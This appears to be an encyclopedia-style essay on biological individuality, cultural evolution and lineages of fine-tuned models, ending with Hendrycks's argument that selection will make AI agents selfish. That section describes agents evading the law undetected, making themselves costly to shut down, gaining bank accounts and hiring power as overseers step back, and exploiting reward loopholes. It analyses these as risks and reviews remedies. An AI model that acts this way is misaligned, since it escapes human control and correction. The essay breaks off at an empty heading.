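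Even if suitable places are rare, a few could be enough to start a change that later spreads far beyond them. Doulcier and colleagues simulated patches arranged from rich to poor in food, with cells able to move only between similar patches. Coordination evolved only in patches with fewer than about 39 units of food, but the coordinated cells then spread back into the rich patches and displaced their ancestors there.

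### Whether the mechanism must be inside the group

Another reply is that a group can be an individual without outgrowing its scaffold. In a footnote to *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, Clarke left open whether individuals must have their individuating mechanisms "within their own skins". She suggested that mechanisms in the environment might be sufficient, especially early on, "so long as they are stable enough that their effect is heritable". On this reading, reeds could help to make each mat an individual only if they lasted through many generations of mats.

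Clarke changed her position in 2016, when she defined individuals by their capacity to undergo selection rather than by actual selection. She argued that individuality should be intrinsic to the unit and not "hostage to facts" about anything else. Unwin Holzapfel (2024) defended Clarke's earlier suggestion against her later one in *Biological Individuality Is Not Necessarily an Intrinsic Property*, using an experiment that Brockhurst, Buckling and Gardner published in 2007.

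The experiment used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some cells make a sticky substance that holds a mat together at the surface of the broth, where there is oxygen. Mutants that make none of it grow faster and share the oxygen, but they weaken the mat. At intervals, the researchers discarded 99.9% of the population and moved the rest to fresh broth. When they did this too often, the mats never became dense enough for cooperation to be beneficial, and when they did it too rarely, the mutants took over. Cooperation was most common when the disturbances came at an intermediate rate.

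Unwin Holzapfel argued that these disturbances police the mat from outside by acting as a bottleneck. He considered the objection that they are mere scaffolds for some internal mechanism, but he found no such mechanism in the mat. Gut microbes, by contrast, are scaffolds when they help regulate an animal's immune system, because the immune system still does the policing.

The case does not fully support his conclusion. It is better evidence that policing can come from outside a group than that a mat is an individual. How far a disturbance reduces variation depends on how many cells survive it, and even if only a thousandth of 100 million cells survive, 100,000 remain. Clarke's 2013 definition also requires demarcation, and the experiment measured cooperation within populations, not whether some mats left more offspring mats than others.

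### Taking the scaffold away

An experiment could distinguish groups that can undergo selection on their own from groups that can do so only because of their surroundings. Researchers would let lineages evolve in separate containers for many generations, then move them to one shared environment, with unevolved ancestors as a control. They would check whether the cells still formed distinct groups, whether some groups founded more new groups than others, and whether new groups resembled the ones they came from. If the evolved lineages did all three and the ancestors did none, selection between groups could continue without the scaffold.

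Finding that a trait had survived would not be enough, because slow growth might persist for a while among cells that no longer lived in groups if no faster mutant had yet appeared. A negative result would also be hard to interpret. Doulcier and colleagues pointed out that a trait may revert because the scaffold was removed too soon, or because there was never a dip in fitness to hold the trait in place. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by scaffolding for longer and trying other patch sizes.

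The closest evidence so far comes from another experiment with *Pseudomonas*, in which glass tubes took the place of reeds. Each lineage had to alternate between a mat and dispersing cells to persist. After ten rounds the mats had become significantly fitter, and the most successful lineage had evolved a simple genetic switch between the two phases. Black, Bourrat and Rainey took the switch as a sign that the lineages were becoming less dependent on the scaffold, but it falls short of showing that lineages could persist without the tubes. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues, 2025) continues work on such systems by combining experimental evolution with reconstructed genealogies.

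Two papers from 2026 affect what such a test should look for. *The first major transition* (2026), which treats the origin of life as a problem of selection at several levels, argues that the emergence of a collective partly suppresses selection among its parts but never eliminates it, so researchers should follow Clarke's advice and measure selection at every level. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* drew attention to transitions that begin when a lineage generates new components from within. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) gives transmissible cancers as one of Rainey's examples. Scaffolding may therefore explain how only some individuals began.

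Even a clear result would not settle the whole disagreement. If the mats vanished when someone cut down the reeds, Bourrat could say that the mats had never been full individuals. Someone who accepted Clarke's footnote could reply that they had been individuals while the reeds stood, just as a fish is an individual although it dies out of water. The second answer is more useful for forecasting evolution in that pond, because counting only cells could give the wrong forecast while the reeds remain. The first is more useful for predicting whether the mats could spread to open water.

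## Views on which selection does not settle what an individual is

Both answers about the reed mats assume that whether something is an individual depends on what selection can do. Other philosophers start with how a living thing holds together during its life. A physiologist may ask which cells belong to a mouse, and the question seems sensible even if the mouse will never breed.

### What the immune system tolerates

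The philosopher David Hull argued that scientists should use their best theories, rather than common sense, to identify individuals. He thought natural selection was the only biological theory developed enough to do this, because centuries of work in physiology and anatomy had produced nothing comparable. In *What is An Organism?*, Pradeu (2010) accepted Hull's principle but replied that immunology does provide such a theory.

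On Pradeu's account, an organism is made up of parts that interact strongly with their neighbours and are all under the control of one immune system. Immune receptors constantly bind to molecules on these parts with moderate strength. If the binding is very weak, the target dies, and if it is very strong, the immune system may destroy or expel it. Pradeu counts anything in the body that stays between these extremes as part of the organism, wherever it came from.

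For decades, immunologists held that the immune system attacks whatever is foreign and spares the body's own cells. Pradeu rejected this because immune cells routinely eat the body's own dying cells, and all known multicellular organisms tolerate many foreign microbes. He proposed that the immune system responds to strong, unusual changes in the molecules it encounters. It can therefore come to tolerate a foreign substance that arrives gradually, in small amounts and without inflammation.

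Clarke doesn't count an elephant's gut bacteria as part of the elephant, but Pradeu counts a mouse's gut bacteria as parts of the mouse, along with the bacteria on its skin and parasites it has tolerated for a long time. The gut bacteria help digest food, and the mouse's immune receptors respond to them much as they respond to its own cells.

This definition applies beyond vertebrates because, as Pradeu pointed out, fruit flies and plants have receptors that detect microbes, and even bacteria have defences against foreign DNA. It also settles some awkward cases. A mule is sterile, but it counts as an organism because it has an immune system. In the sea squirt *Botryllus*, the small animals in a colony share blood vessels and one system for recognizing tissue, so Pradeu counts the colony as the organism.

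Pregnancy is a harder case for his view. He used a mother's tolerance of her fetus as evidence against the older theory, but the fetus then seems to be part of the mother, because it is in her body and is not rejected. A biologist counting offspring needs to treat it as a new individual, at least by the time it is born.

Pradeu still gave selection a role. He rejected Janzen's view that an aphid clone is one individual, because aphids inherit different *Buchnera* bacteria from their mothers. A single-letter DNA mutation in these bacteria can greatly change how well an aphid survives heat. The aphid together with its bacteria is then both an organism and a unit of selection. Clarke reached a similar conclusion from non-genetic inheritance. The two approaches agree about aphids because the bacteria pass from mother to daughter, but they disagree about the mouse because most gut bacteria are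 not passed on this way.

In *Combining physiological and evolutionary individuality*, Pradeu (2016) complained that philosophers had discussed almost only evolutionary accounts. He proposed recognizing two kinds of biological individual, physiological and evolutionary.

### Metabolism shared among lineages

Dupré and O'Malley (2009), in *Varieties of Living Things*, argued that life arises when things that form lineages collaborate in metabolism, the chemical reactions by which living things obtain and use energy and materials. The things that form lineages are usually not the things that metabolize as wholes. A person's own cells descend from one fertilized egg but depend on bacteria of many other lineages for digestion. Dupré and O'Malley therefore count a functioning human as the whole association of these cells and microbes. By the same reasoning, a *Medicago* plant and the bacteria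 in its roots would form one metabolic whole, whereas Clarke counts the partners separately.

Dupré and O'Malley also claimed that these wholes are the most fundamental units of selection. They use "units of selection" in a different sense from Clarke, so the two views do not directly contradict each other. Hull had distinguished replicators, which are copied, from interactors, which interact with the environment as wholes and whose success determines which replicators are copied. Dupré and O'Malley mean interactors. An elephant and its gut bacteria face drought and disease together, and what happens to the elephant affects all the lineages inside it.

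Clarke asks whether the combination of a host and its microbes has descendants that resemble it. An elephant with an unusually efficient strain of gut bacteria may succeed as an interactor and have extra calves, but her calves are no more likely than other calves to pick up that strain. Forecasting evolution therefore requires asking Clarke's question, while explaining why this elephant thrived requires looking at the elephant and her bacteria together.

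### Organizations that maintain themselves

Clarke's book also considers a view that Dupré calls individuality as autonomy and credits to Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's *Biological Autonomy* (2015). On this view, an individual is an organization that maintains itself because its parts sustain one another. An animal's heart, for example, pumps blood to the lungs, which supply the oxygen the heart needs. Such an organization need not reproduce, so a mule can be as much an individual as a horse. Clarke, however, requires a capacity for selection, which the mule lacks.

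Sterner thought that even evolutionary biologists have reason to count mules, for instance to estimate how much interbreeding reduces the fitness of horses and donkeys. He suggested that one could define an individual by its capacity to complete a life cycle, without mentioning selection, and thought that recent work on autonomy might fit this approach.

Dupré and O'Malley doubted that autonomy singles out the familiar animals as individuals. No large animal can carry out all the metabolism it needs without microbes, and in some insects, bacteria called *Wolbachia* largely control reproduction. If carrying out some metabolic processes independently is enough for autonomy, then mitochondria are autonomous too. A defender of autonomy could reply that an animal's self-maintaining organization includes its microbes, but the individual would then be much the same as Dupré and O'Malley's metabolic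 whole.

### Four jobs for one concept

Each of these rivals is designed for work outside evolutionary biology. Sterner argued that accounts based on the capacity for selection have trouble even within it, because evolutionary biologists use the concept of an individual for four tasks:

- classifying living things by how far they are individuals;
- choosing the right model of how a population evolves;
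- making comparisons that hold across many species;
- explaining how new kinds of individual evolve.

Defining individuals by their capacity to undergo selection can be inadequate for comparing species. A biologist who wants to relate lifespan to the environment must decide whether to record the age of a single coral polyp or of the whole colony. Even if she knows how far each can undergo selection, she still does not know which one's aging is comparable to a mouse's.

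When choosing a model, biologists often ask whether a group's success has become independent of the average success of its parts. A germ line creates this independence in the human body, but Sterner pointed out that a few winner-takes-all contests among the cells would have the same mathematical result. Most cells would leave no lasting descendants, yet they would compete fiercely. This independence is therefore not the same as policing.

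Sterner's most important example concerns adaptation. Some bacteria that navigate by the Earth's magnetic field live in spherical groups of up to 40 cells. Dupré and O'Malley reported that the cells all divide at the same time to form a new group, and that these bacteria may never live as single cells. Sterner imagined a group in which every cell contributes one daughter to each new group. If one of 40 cells carries a useful mutation, every descendant group will also have one mutant and 39 ordinary cells. No cell outgrows another, so there is no selection within the groups, but without further mutations the useful type never exceeds 2.5% of any group. If each new group instead grew from a single cell, a group founded by the mutant would consist entirely of mutants.

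A group can therefore have perfect policing and still be poor at evolving adaptations. This doesn't refute Clarke, who did not claim that selection would produce adaptations, and it doesn't affect her argument for counting aphids. But a biologist who wants to explain how complex bodies evolved needs a further concept. Godfrey-Smith's paradigm populations come closer to meeting that need, since he defines them by their ability to evolve complex adaptations.

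Sterner concluded that biologists should keep several concepts of the individual and judge each by the task it serves. This pluralism doesn't rule out a general concept as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the situation to a toolbox, since dividing tools into hammers and saws does not show that "tool" is a useless category. It also warns that splitting a concept may not end the disputes, because each narrower category is likely to contain a lot of variety too.

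According to Dupré, Clarke accepts that different questions need different concepts, but criticizes "lazy pluralists" who refuse to reduce them to a manageable number. Dupré, who says people often regard him as a rather extreme pluralist, replied that he knew of nobody who held the views she described.

### Species that allow selection inside them

Some defenders of selection also deny that every individual must work like an organism. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, argued that species are Darwinian individuals too. A species begins when it splits from another, lasts for a time and ends in extinction. It may leave daughter species that resemble it more than they resemble other species, and its traits can affect how many it leaves.

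An organism has a skin and organs that depend on one another. A sexual species has neither, but its members breed only with one another. Gould and Lloyd compared this reproductive isolation to an immune system because it keeps outsiders from mixing with the species even when they live in the same place.

They also argued that a species gains little from suppressing selection among its members. A cell line that outgrows its neighbours can kill an animal, but a type of organism that outbreeds its neighbours may leave the species better adapted. A species whose members differ in their tolerance of heat may also survive a change in climate that wipes out a more uniform one. This variation need not have evolved for the good of the species, since selection among species requires only that the variation affects how well they do.

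This supports Clarke's claim that very different mechanisms can produce the capacity for selection. In her terms, reproductive isolation is a demarcation mechanism, and it does for species some of what skin does for animals. But species fit less easily under her 2013 definition, which also requires policing, meaning mechanisms that suppress selection within the individual. Gould and Lloyd allowed that gene flow between populations could be seen as diluting selection within a species, but they did not think species needed to suppress it effectively. Clarke's later definition, which does not require both kinds of mechanism, accommodates species more easily.

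Her measure of the share of selection that acts between groups would still probably give species a low score, since organisms usually reproduce far more often than species split. But for Gould and Lloyd, selection inside a species is one source of its strength. This suggests that policing matters for organisms because competition among their parts harms them, and that it may not be part of individuality in general. When Gould and Lloyd wrote, few cases of species selection were well documented, which they blamed on biologists looking only for adaptations of whole species. Their argument is therefore better support for how species could be important units of selection than for how often they are.

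### Whether individuals are processes

Dupré objects that Clarke's metaphysics is inconsistent with leaving the number of lineages in Pando, the old aspen grove, to biologists' choice. Clarke describes biological individuals as substances, which are things that remain the same through change and belong to a definite kind. One purpose of such a kind is to determine how many members there are, which it fails to do if we can choose the count.

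Dupré's solution is to regard organisms and lineages as processes, which can split or merge and can have vague boundaries. Nobody expects a river to have an exact number of tributaries until someone decides how large an inflow must be to count. On this view, Pando unsurprisingly has no exact number of parts. However, not every group of organisms is a single process. Dupré (2017) argued in *The metaphysics of evolution* that only sexual species meet the conditions for being individual processes.

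According to Dupré, Clarke replies that her talk of substances is optional and that the debate makes little difference to her project. This seems right for Pando. Whether a biologist calls the grove a process or a substance, she must still decide how far two parts have to diverge before she counts them separately, and a bad decision leads to the same error.

The choice matters more when Clarke compares her view with its rivals. One of her complaints about the metabolic account is that it "will not deliver precision about boundaries or counting". If individuals are processes, that complaint is much weaker, and her own account does not give a precise count for Pando either. She could answer that her account at least gives biologists an aim, which is to forecast accurately how traits will change. Vague boundaries are then a problem only when they make the forecast worse. The metabolic account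 would need a similar test, such as how well the chosen whole explains digestion or survival.

Clarke doesn't claim that the rival concepts are useless, but Dupré reports that she cautiously ranks the evolutionary concept above them because scientists can use it for a wider variety of work. He doubts this, since most research in molecular biology, physiology and ecology has little immediate connection with evolution. They may be judging the concept by different measures, Clarke by how many kinds of work it is useful for and Dupré by how much of biologists' work uses it.

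### What the parties disagree about

Most of the disagreement is about what the concept of an individual should be used for. Clarke and Pradeu can agree that a mouse acquires many of its gut bacteria from its surroundings, that its immune system tolerates them and that they help it digest food. A researcher studying infection has good reason to count the bacteria as part of the mouse, while one forecasting how mice will evolve has good reason to leave out those that young mice do not inherit. Neither needs to consider the other mistaken, and Pradeu's two kinds of individual allow for both answers.

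Some disagreements would remain even if everyone specified a task. Two biologists who both want to forecast evolution can still disagree about whether an animal and its microbes form a unit of selection. Evidence can help settle this, but they would need to find out whether successful combinations recur among the offspring more often than they would if animals and microbes were paired at random. Gould and Lloyd's claim also concerns evolution itself, because biologists who ignore selection between species may misjudge why some groups of species became common.

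Neither side in the dispute over whether individuals are substances or processes has described an experiment that would settle it, and a biologist could make the same forecasts with either view. The dispute matters mainly for judging definitions, because someone who thinks individuals are processes will not reject a definition merely for leaving some boundaries vague.

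## Whether ideas, artifacts and trained models form populations that evolve by selection

Gould and Lloyd applied the theory of selection to species, and others have applied it outside biology. Lewontin's conditions don't mention genes or cells, so songs, tools and computer programs might meet them too.

### Memes and general Darwinism

In 1976 Dawkins proposed that culture has its own replicators, which he called memes. A meme is an idea, tune or fashion that spreads by imitation. He expected any new kind of replicator to "start a new kind of evolution" (quoted in *Universal Darwinism and Human History*). Dennett defended memes by describing selection as a procedure that works in any material, much as long division works with a pen or a pencil. The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen extended the theory to business, treating habits and company routines as the replicators.

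In *Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) treated whether culture evolves by selection as an empirical question. He asked whether culture shows variation, competition and inheritance, and accepted that a theory of evolution fails wherever any of these is missing.

The critics agree that culture changes gradually and that its present state depends on its past. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguished this claim from two stronger ones. One is that culture evolves by selection, which requires heritable differences in success. The other is that it evolves by replication, in which items copy themselves as genes do. Memetics depends on replication but Lewontin's conditions do not, so selection could still have a role in culture even if memetics failed. Claidière and colleagues think culture evolves by selection only in certain circumstances.

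The philosopher Tim Lewens read one major school of research on cultural evolution as making only the modest claim. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, agreed that some of the school's models need only that claim, but doubted that those models added much to existing explanations. He thought the researchers' own statements suggested that they had a more ambitious aim, to explain how cultural items improve over many generations.

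### Copying and reconstruction

Sperber (2000) argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* that a series of similar items, each causing the next, may not involve inheritance. For one item to be a copy of another, the original must cause it, it must resemble the original, and the information behind the resemblance must come from the original. Contagious laughter does not meet the third condition, because one person's laugh triggers a similar laugh in someone who already knew how to laugh.

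Much of culture involves some reconstruction of this kind. Claidière and colleagues gave the example of a student who corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake while taking notes. A child can learn the sound of the word "dog" by imitation, but has to work out for herself that it applies to all dogs, not only terriers. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, added that people pass on culture mainly through argument, communication and selective trust, whose function may not be faithful copying.

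A defender of selection can reply that Lewontin did not require perfect copies. Some traditions last for centuries, which might suggest that people copy them accurately enough for selection to work. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, tested this inference with simulations. They represented cultural items as 100 points scattered over a square. In each round, new items replaced the old ones, and each new item tended to land nearer the centre than the item that prompted it. The population became stable even without accurate copying or any preference for some items over others.

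Hawaiian provides an example of this with real words. When its speakers borrow from English, they change both "b" and "f" to "p", and "r" to "l". The Hawaiian versions are stable because speakers all make the same changes, which also erase some of the differences between the original words. A tradition's longevity is therefore weak evidence that people inherit its variants.

Simple arithmetic shows how far such adjustments limit selection. Suppose that everyone finds one version of a song easiest, and that learners shift whatever they hear towards it. Let d be the average distance of songs from the easy version, and let s be how much further from it the most popular teachers are. If learners keep a share h of their teachers' distance, the average in the next generation is

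d′ = h(d + s)

and it stops changing when d = hs/(1 − h). If learners keep half of the distance, songs settle only one s away from the easy version, however long selection continues. If they keep 90%, songs settle nine times as far away, and if they keep 99%, 99 times as far. Selection works in all three cases, but it can build elaborate songs only where learners preserve most of what they hear.

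### Too many parents

To apply Price's equation, a researcher has to know which ancestors influenced which descendants. Nettle (2020) argued in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that much of culture lacks one-way links from ancestor to descendant. In his example, one person suggests a theory, a second drafts a paper about it, the first finds a flaw in the draft, and the second changes her next talk. Each has influenced the other, so neither is simply the parent. The sounds of a native language fit the idea of inheritance better, because children learn them early and may change them little afterwards.

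A researcher can avoid two-way influence by counting performances of a song instead of singers, since a later performance cannot affect an earlier one. Price's equation allows a performance to have several parents, but a singer may have heard hundreds of earlier performances, and films or world events may also have affected how she sings. Nettle cited Godfrey-Smith's remark that too many parents amount to no parents at all. The arithmetic is the same as for groups with many founders, so if 200 earlier performances contribute equally, an outstanding one passes on only half a percent of its advantage.

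Counting performances also changes the theory's subject from people to songs. People become the environment in which songs evolve, and the songs inherit, so humans do not have a second system of inheritance alongside their genes.

### Trends without selection

People often change culture on purpose or in predictable directions, whereas genetic mutations are mostly random with respect to what an organism needs. Nettle showed why this matters by simulating 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each new singer learned from five earlier ones, and Nettle tracked how unpredictable the songs were. He ran three versions:

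- Simpler songs attracted more learners, who reproduced on average what they had heard.
- Learners chose teachers at random but simplified the songs slightly.
- Complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified them by more than this preference could offset.

Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs of the trend look almost identical. Selection caused the trend in the first version, was absent from the second and opposed the trend in the third. An observer who saw only the trend could not tell which of these had happened.

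Laboratory experiments show that systematic changes in transmission can have large effects. In a typical design, one person hears a story and retells it to the next, who retells it again. Every version has exactly one descendant, so there is no selection, yet regular grammar and common musical rhythms have emerged in such chains. Because these experiments exclude selection by design, they can't show how much it matters elsewhere. Nettle described a study by Eriksson and Coultas that used disgusting stories to measure both selection and changes in transmission. Disgusting content had an advantage both when people chose what to read and when they retold it.

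Nettle would reserve the word "Darwinian" for cases in which selection explains much of the apparent design. Lewens's *Cultural Selection* argues that cultural adaptation does not require selection, and combines selection with attraction, the tendency of people's changes to converge. Defenders of general Darwinism can accept all this and reply that ideas still compete after people deliberately improve them. They are right, because directed variation doesn't prevent selection. But anyone who claims that selection produced a cultural trend must measure which variants left more descendants.

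### Cornets and cars

It is also unclear what reproduces in the case of artifacts. Cars don't make other cars. Factories build them from designs, engineers borrow from earlier designs, and drivers form habits that affect what they buy next. We could therefore count cars, designs or habits, and which car is most successful may depend on which we count. For example, one car might sell a million units and influence no later design, while another sells a thousand but has its gearbox adopted by every later manufacturer. The first does better in a population of cars, and the second in a population of designs.

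Depending on a factory does not in itself prevent something from being a reproducer, since Godfrey-Smith's category of scaffolded reproducers includes viruses, which also depend on outside machinery. As with aphids, the success and the inheritance must belong to the same kind of unit.

Makers also borrow from one another. In 2007 the biologist Ilya Tëmkin and the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge tested whether biologists' methods for building family trees, which group things by shared features, work on musical instruments, including cornets. They compared the cornet trees with the instrument's well-documented history. The two matched poorly, largely because makers copied features from instruments outside their own line. Veloz, Tëmkin and Gabora later used a network of concepts to infer the history of another instrument, the Baltic psaltery, in *A Conceptual Network-Based Approach to Inferring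 the Cultural Evolutionary History* (2012).

Gray, Greenhill and Ross acknowledged that cultural histories are often far from tree-like, but still thought tree-building methods were useful, and argued that descent with modification does not require anything like memes. Borrowing between lineages is a greater problem for reconstructing history than for selection, since bacteria take genes from one another and still evolve by selection. But borrowing does affect what the unit of selection is. If a cornet's valves, bell and tubing each come from a different maker's design, the separate features may be better candidates for the unit than the whole instrument.

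Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016) avoided the question of ancestry in their study of American cars, *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*. They used eBay's parts finder to list 3,575 car and truck models that 172 manufacturers produced between 1896 and 2014. They treated a model's first year of production as its birth and its last as its extinction, and used a method from the study of fossils to estimate how birth and extinction rates changed over time.

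The birth and extinction rates of car models both fell about fourfold. Extinctions have outnumbered births since the 1980s, although the surviving models have tended to last longer. In 2014, 135 models were in production, and the estimated yearly rates were 0.103 births and 0.118 extinctions per model. At those rates, the total would fall to about 108 in 15 years. Gjesfjeld and colleagues also tested whether economic output, the price of oil or the number of other models on the market influenced the rates. The number of other models fitted the data much better than economic output or the price of oil, which they interpreted as evidence of competition.

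This suggests that a crowded market makes it harder to launch a car model or keep one on sale. It does not show evolution by selection, because the study did not record which model descended from which, or whether new models inherited the features that had made older ones successful. A model's name can also survive several complete redesigns, so a model may have lasted because its name, rather than its design, was valuable.

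### Family trees of trained models

A trained model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer has set by processing large amounts of data. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a narrower task. The existing model is called the base model, or parent, and the new model is its child. Many developers publish their models on the website Hugging Face and record the parent there.

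Fine-tuning meets Sperber's test for copying better than most culture does. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, so much of the information that makes the two alike comes directly from the parent. The parent is also easier to identify than the parent of a song, if the developer names it.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models from the site. One base model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 children had children of their own. Some lines in other families were nearly 40 generations deep.

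They measured resemblance by comparing the text that accompanies each model rather than its weights. This text includes labels for the model's task, language and licence, and often a longer description called a model card. Their main measure gave more weight to shared terms that are rare across the site. Five other measures showed the same general pattern. They left out merges, which combine two or more models, so that each child had only one parent.

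Models from the same family were much more alike than models paired at random. But siblings were usually more like each other than like their parent, whereas random mutation would make them less alike. If each child independently had a 15% chance of changing a label at random, parent and child would agree 85% of the time, and siblings about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). Laufer and colleagues concluded that developers' changes are frequent and directed, so siblings depart from their parent in similar ways.

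| Feature | What happened between parent and child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Changed in 15% of cases, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to more open ones |
| Task | Changed in 23% of cases, with about 95% of changes fitting a single order of tasks |
| Language | Usually narrowed from many languages to a few, most often English |
| Model card | About half as long in the child, and more often computer-generated |

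Some of the similarity between sibling models may come from how their labels are recorded. If all the children that change a label change it in the same way, siblings agree with each other more often than with their parent only when more than half of the children change it. If 60% change it, for example, siblings agree 52% of the time, and parent and child agree 40% of the time. On average, licences and tasks change much less often than that. Either the changes are concentrated in families where nearly every child makes the same change, or other labels account for the similarity. One of these could be the label that names a model's parent, since siblings share it and the parent does not have it. Software that fills in descriptions automatically would have a similar effect. Comparing the models' weights instead of their labels would avoid this problem.

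Two papers address how to establish a model's ancestry. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model except the base has exactly one parent, which is false for merged models. It also assumes that no intermediate model is missing, which is false when one was never published. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) criticizes an earlier method for requiring the fine-tuning data, which someone hiding a model's origin is unlikely to reveal. Better methods of this kind could find relationships that developers never recorded, a gap that Laufer and colleagues named as a limitation of their data.

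### Developers' changes and differences in success

Laufer and colleagues hypothesized that models are evolving under pressure from their surroundings, such as developers' preference for open licences and demand for products in English. Nettle's simulations show that even if they are right, the trends may not be due to selection. Selection would mean that models with certain traits have more children, whereas a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term of Price's equation.

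A trait can become more common even when selection acts against it. In an invented example, five models have open licences and five have restrictive ones. Each open model has two children, which keep its licence. Each restrictive model has four children, and developers give two of them an open licence. The share of open licences rises from 50% to 67% (20 of 30 children), although restrictive models had twice as many children. In Price's equation, selection contributes −17 percentage points and developers' licence changes contribute +33.

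The Hugging Face records could help show which process is at work, because they include both the labels and the number of recorded children. A researcher could check whether openly licensed models have more children than restrictively licensed ones of the same age, size and maker. Until someone does this, the evidence for selection among models remains weak, though the evidence for descent and directed change is good.

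### Rating songs, artifacts and models

Godfrey-Smith's five measures of how well a population can evolve help show where evidence is missing. The ratings below are rough, and most are guesses.

| Measure | Songs, stories and words | Designs of cars and instruments | Lineages of trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| V (variation) | High, supported by retelling experiments | High, supported only by the number of car models | High, supported for labels |
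| H (heredity) | Low for retold stories, supported; higher for native speech sounds, a guess | Intermediate, a guess | Intermediate for labels, supported; high for weights, a guess |
| C (smoothness of the fitness landscape) | Intermediate, a guess | Intermediate, a guess | Intermediate, a guess |
| S (dependence on the members' own character) | Intermediate, a guess | Intermediate, a guess | Low to intermediate, a guess |
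| α (reproductive competition) | Low to intermediate, a guess | Intermediate, with indirect support from cars | Low to intermediate, a guess |

The rating for heredity among models has the best support. Models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do, and 85% of children keep their parent's licence. That percentage alone would be weak evidence, because a few licences are so common that unrelated models often share one. Neither finding shows how faithfully a child inherits its parent's behaviour, which fine-tuning may be intended to change.

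C, the smoothness of the fitness landscape, is the hardest to judge. A slightly lighter car may be slightly cheaper to run, which suggests a smooth landscape, but a cornet with half a valve is useless. A small improvement in a model may bring it a few more users, or many more if it moves the model to the top of a ranking.

It is also uncertain whether models compete. Copying one model's file does not prevent anyone from copying another's, but models may compete for developers' limited time and computing power. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, in which rapid growth later slowed. The slowdown could be due to competition from newer families or to a shortage of developers who still had a use for the older models.

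S is low if models succeed mainly because of who published them. Laufer and colleagues reported that models with a permanent identifier like those used for academic papers had 29 times as many downloads as models without one. The identifier may make a model more visible or trustworthy, or developers may request one mainly for models that are already popular. An experiment could separate a model's merits from its circumstances by publishing the same weights from a well-known account and an unknown one. Any consistent difference in the number of descendants would have to come from something other than the weights.

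## The argument that selection will make AI agents selfish, and the reply from domestication

Trained models have descendants, but there is little evidence so far that some have more than others because of their own traits. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) still expected selection to become a powerful influence on AI, and argued that it would favour systems that act against human interests. He was mainly concerned with AI agents, which are trained models given instructions, tools and memory so they can carry out tasks with little supervision. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI systems are more like domesticated animals than wild ones, and that breeding need not make anything selfish.

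### Hendrycks's premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents will differ from one another, later agents will resemble earlier ones, and some kinds will spread more than others. They will therefore meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition between firms and between states will weaken deliberate human control over which agents spread.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
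4. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks thought that AI would easily meet Lewontin's conditions. People want agents for different purposes, and developers copy or imitate the ones that do well. In his view, even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because its developers reuse designs and data that worked before. But he required only that each version resemble the one before it, and that requirement is too weak. All agents might resemble their predecessors only because every firm trains on much the same text. For selection to work, a successful agent's successors must resemble it more than they resemble its rivals.

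Hendrycks imagined a company that uses an AI agent to produce advertisements, to show how competition could weaken control. People check the agent's work at first, but stop after months without needing to correct it. Later they give it broader goals, a bank account and the power to hire staff, and companies that keep more control lose business. He saw a similar trend in the history of AI. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas later systems learned for themselves, performed better and were much harder to understand. This trend is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but weaker evidence that they will stop choosing which systems to build.

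### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defined selfishness as "egoistic or nepotistic behavior which increases propagation, often at the expense of others". Selfishness in this sense requires no intention. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. Genes for killing cubs can therefore spread even though no lion is trying to spread them.

He expected something similar among AI agents. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other firms may copy it. Or suppose one agent is easy to switch off, while a company's operations depend so heavily on another that removing it would be expensive. The company is more likely to keep the second, even if neither agent has any wish to survive.

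This definition of selfishness is very broad. Hendrycks said that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, and that could describe an agent that does exactly what its owner asked. Selection favours whatever increases propagation, so the premise that it favours selfishness is almost true by definition. His worrying conclusion also depends on the claim that the behaviour that spreads will include deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seeking power.

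Boudry and Friederich define selfishness more narrowly than Hendrycks does. They call an AI agent selfish to the extent that it pursues its own survival, and potentially its reproduction, as a goal regardless of what its designers want.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposed three kinds of remedy. He thought that all of them had flaws and would work better in combination:

- Designed motives: developers can reward good behaviour during training, though agents often find loopholes. One agent scored highly in a boat-racing game by circling the same three targets instead of finishing the course. To stop an agent from taking one moral theory to an extreme, Hendrycks suggested a simulated parliament in which delegates for several theories bargain and vote.
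- Internal constraints: an "artificial conscience", a module separate from the rest of the agent, can block unacceptable actions. Tools for inspecting an agent's workings could reveal harmful plans.
- Institutions: human regulators could restrain dangerous agents, and so could coalitions of AI agents.

Hendrycks's own reasoning implies that good motives and constraints are not enough, because a developer who leaves them out may gain an advantage. Institutions matter most to his case because they can change which agents succeed.

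### Blind and directed selection

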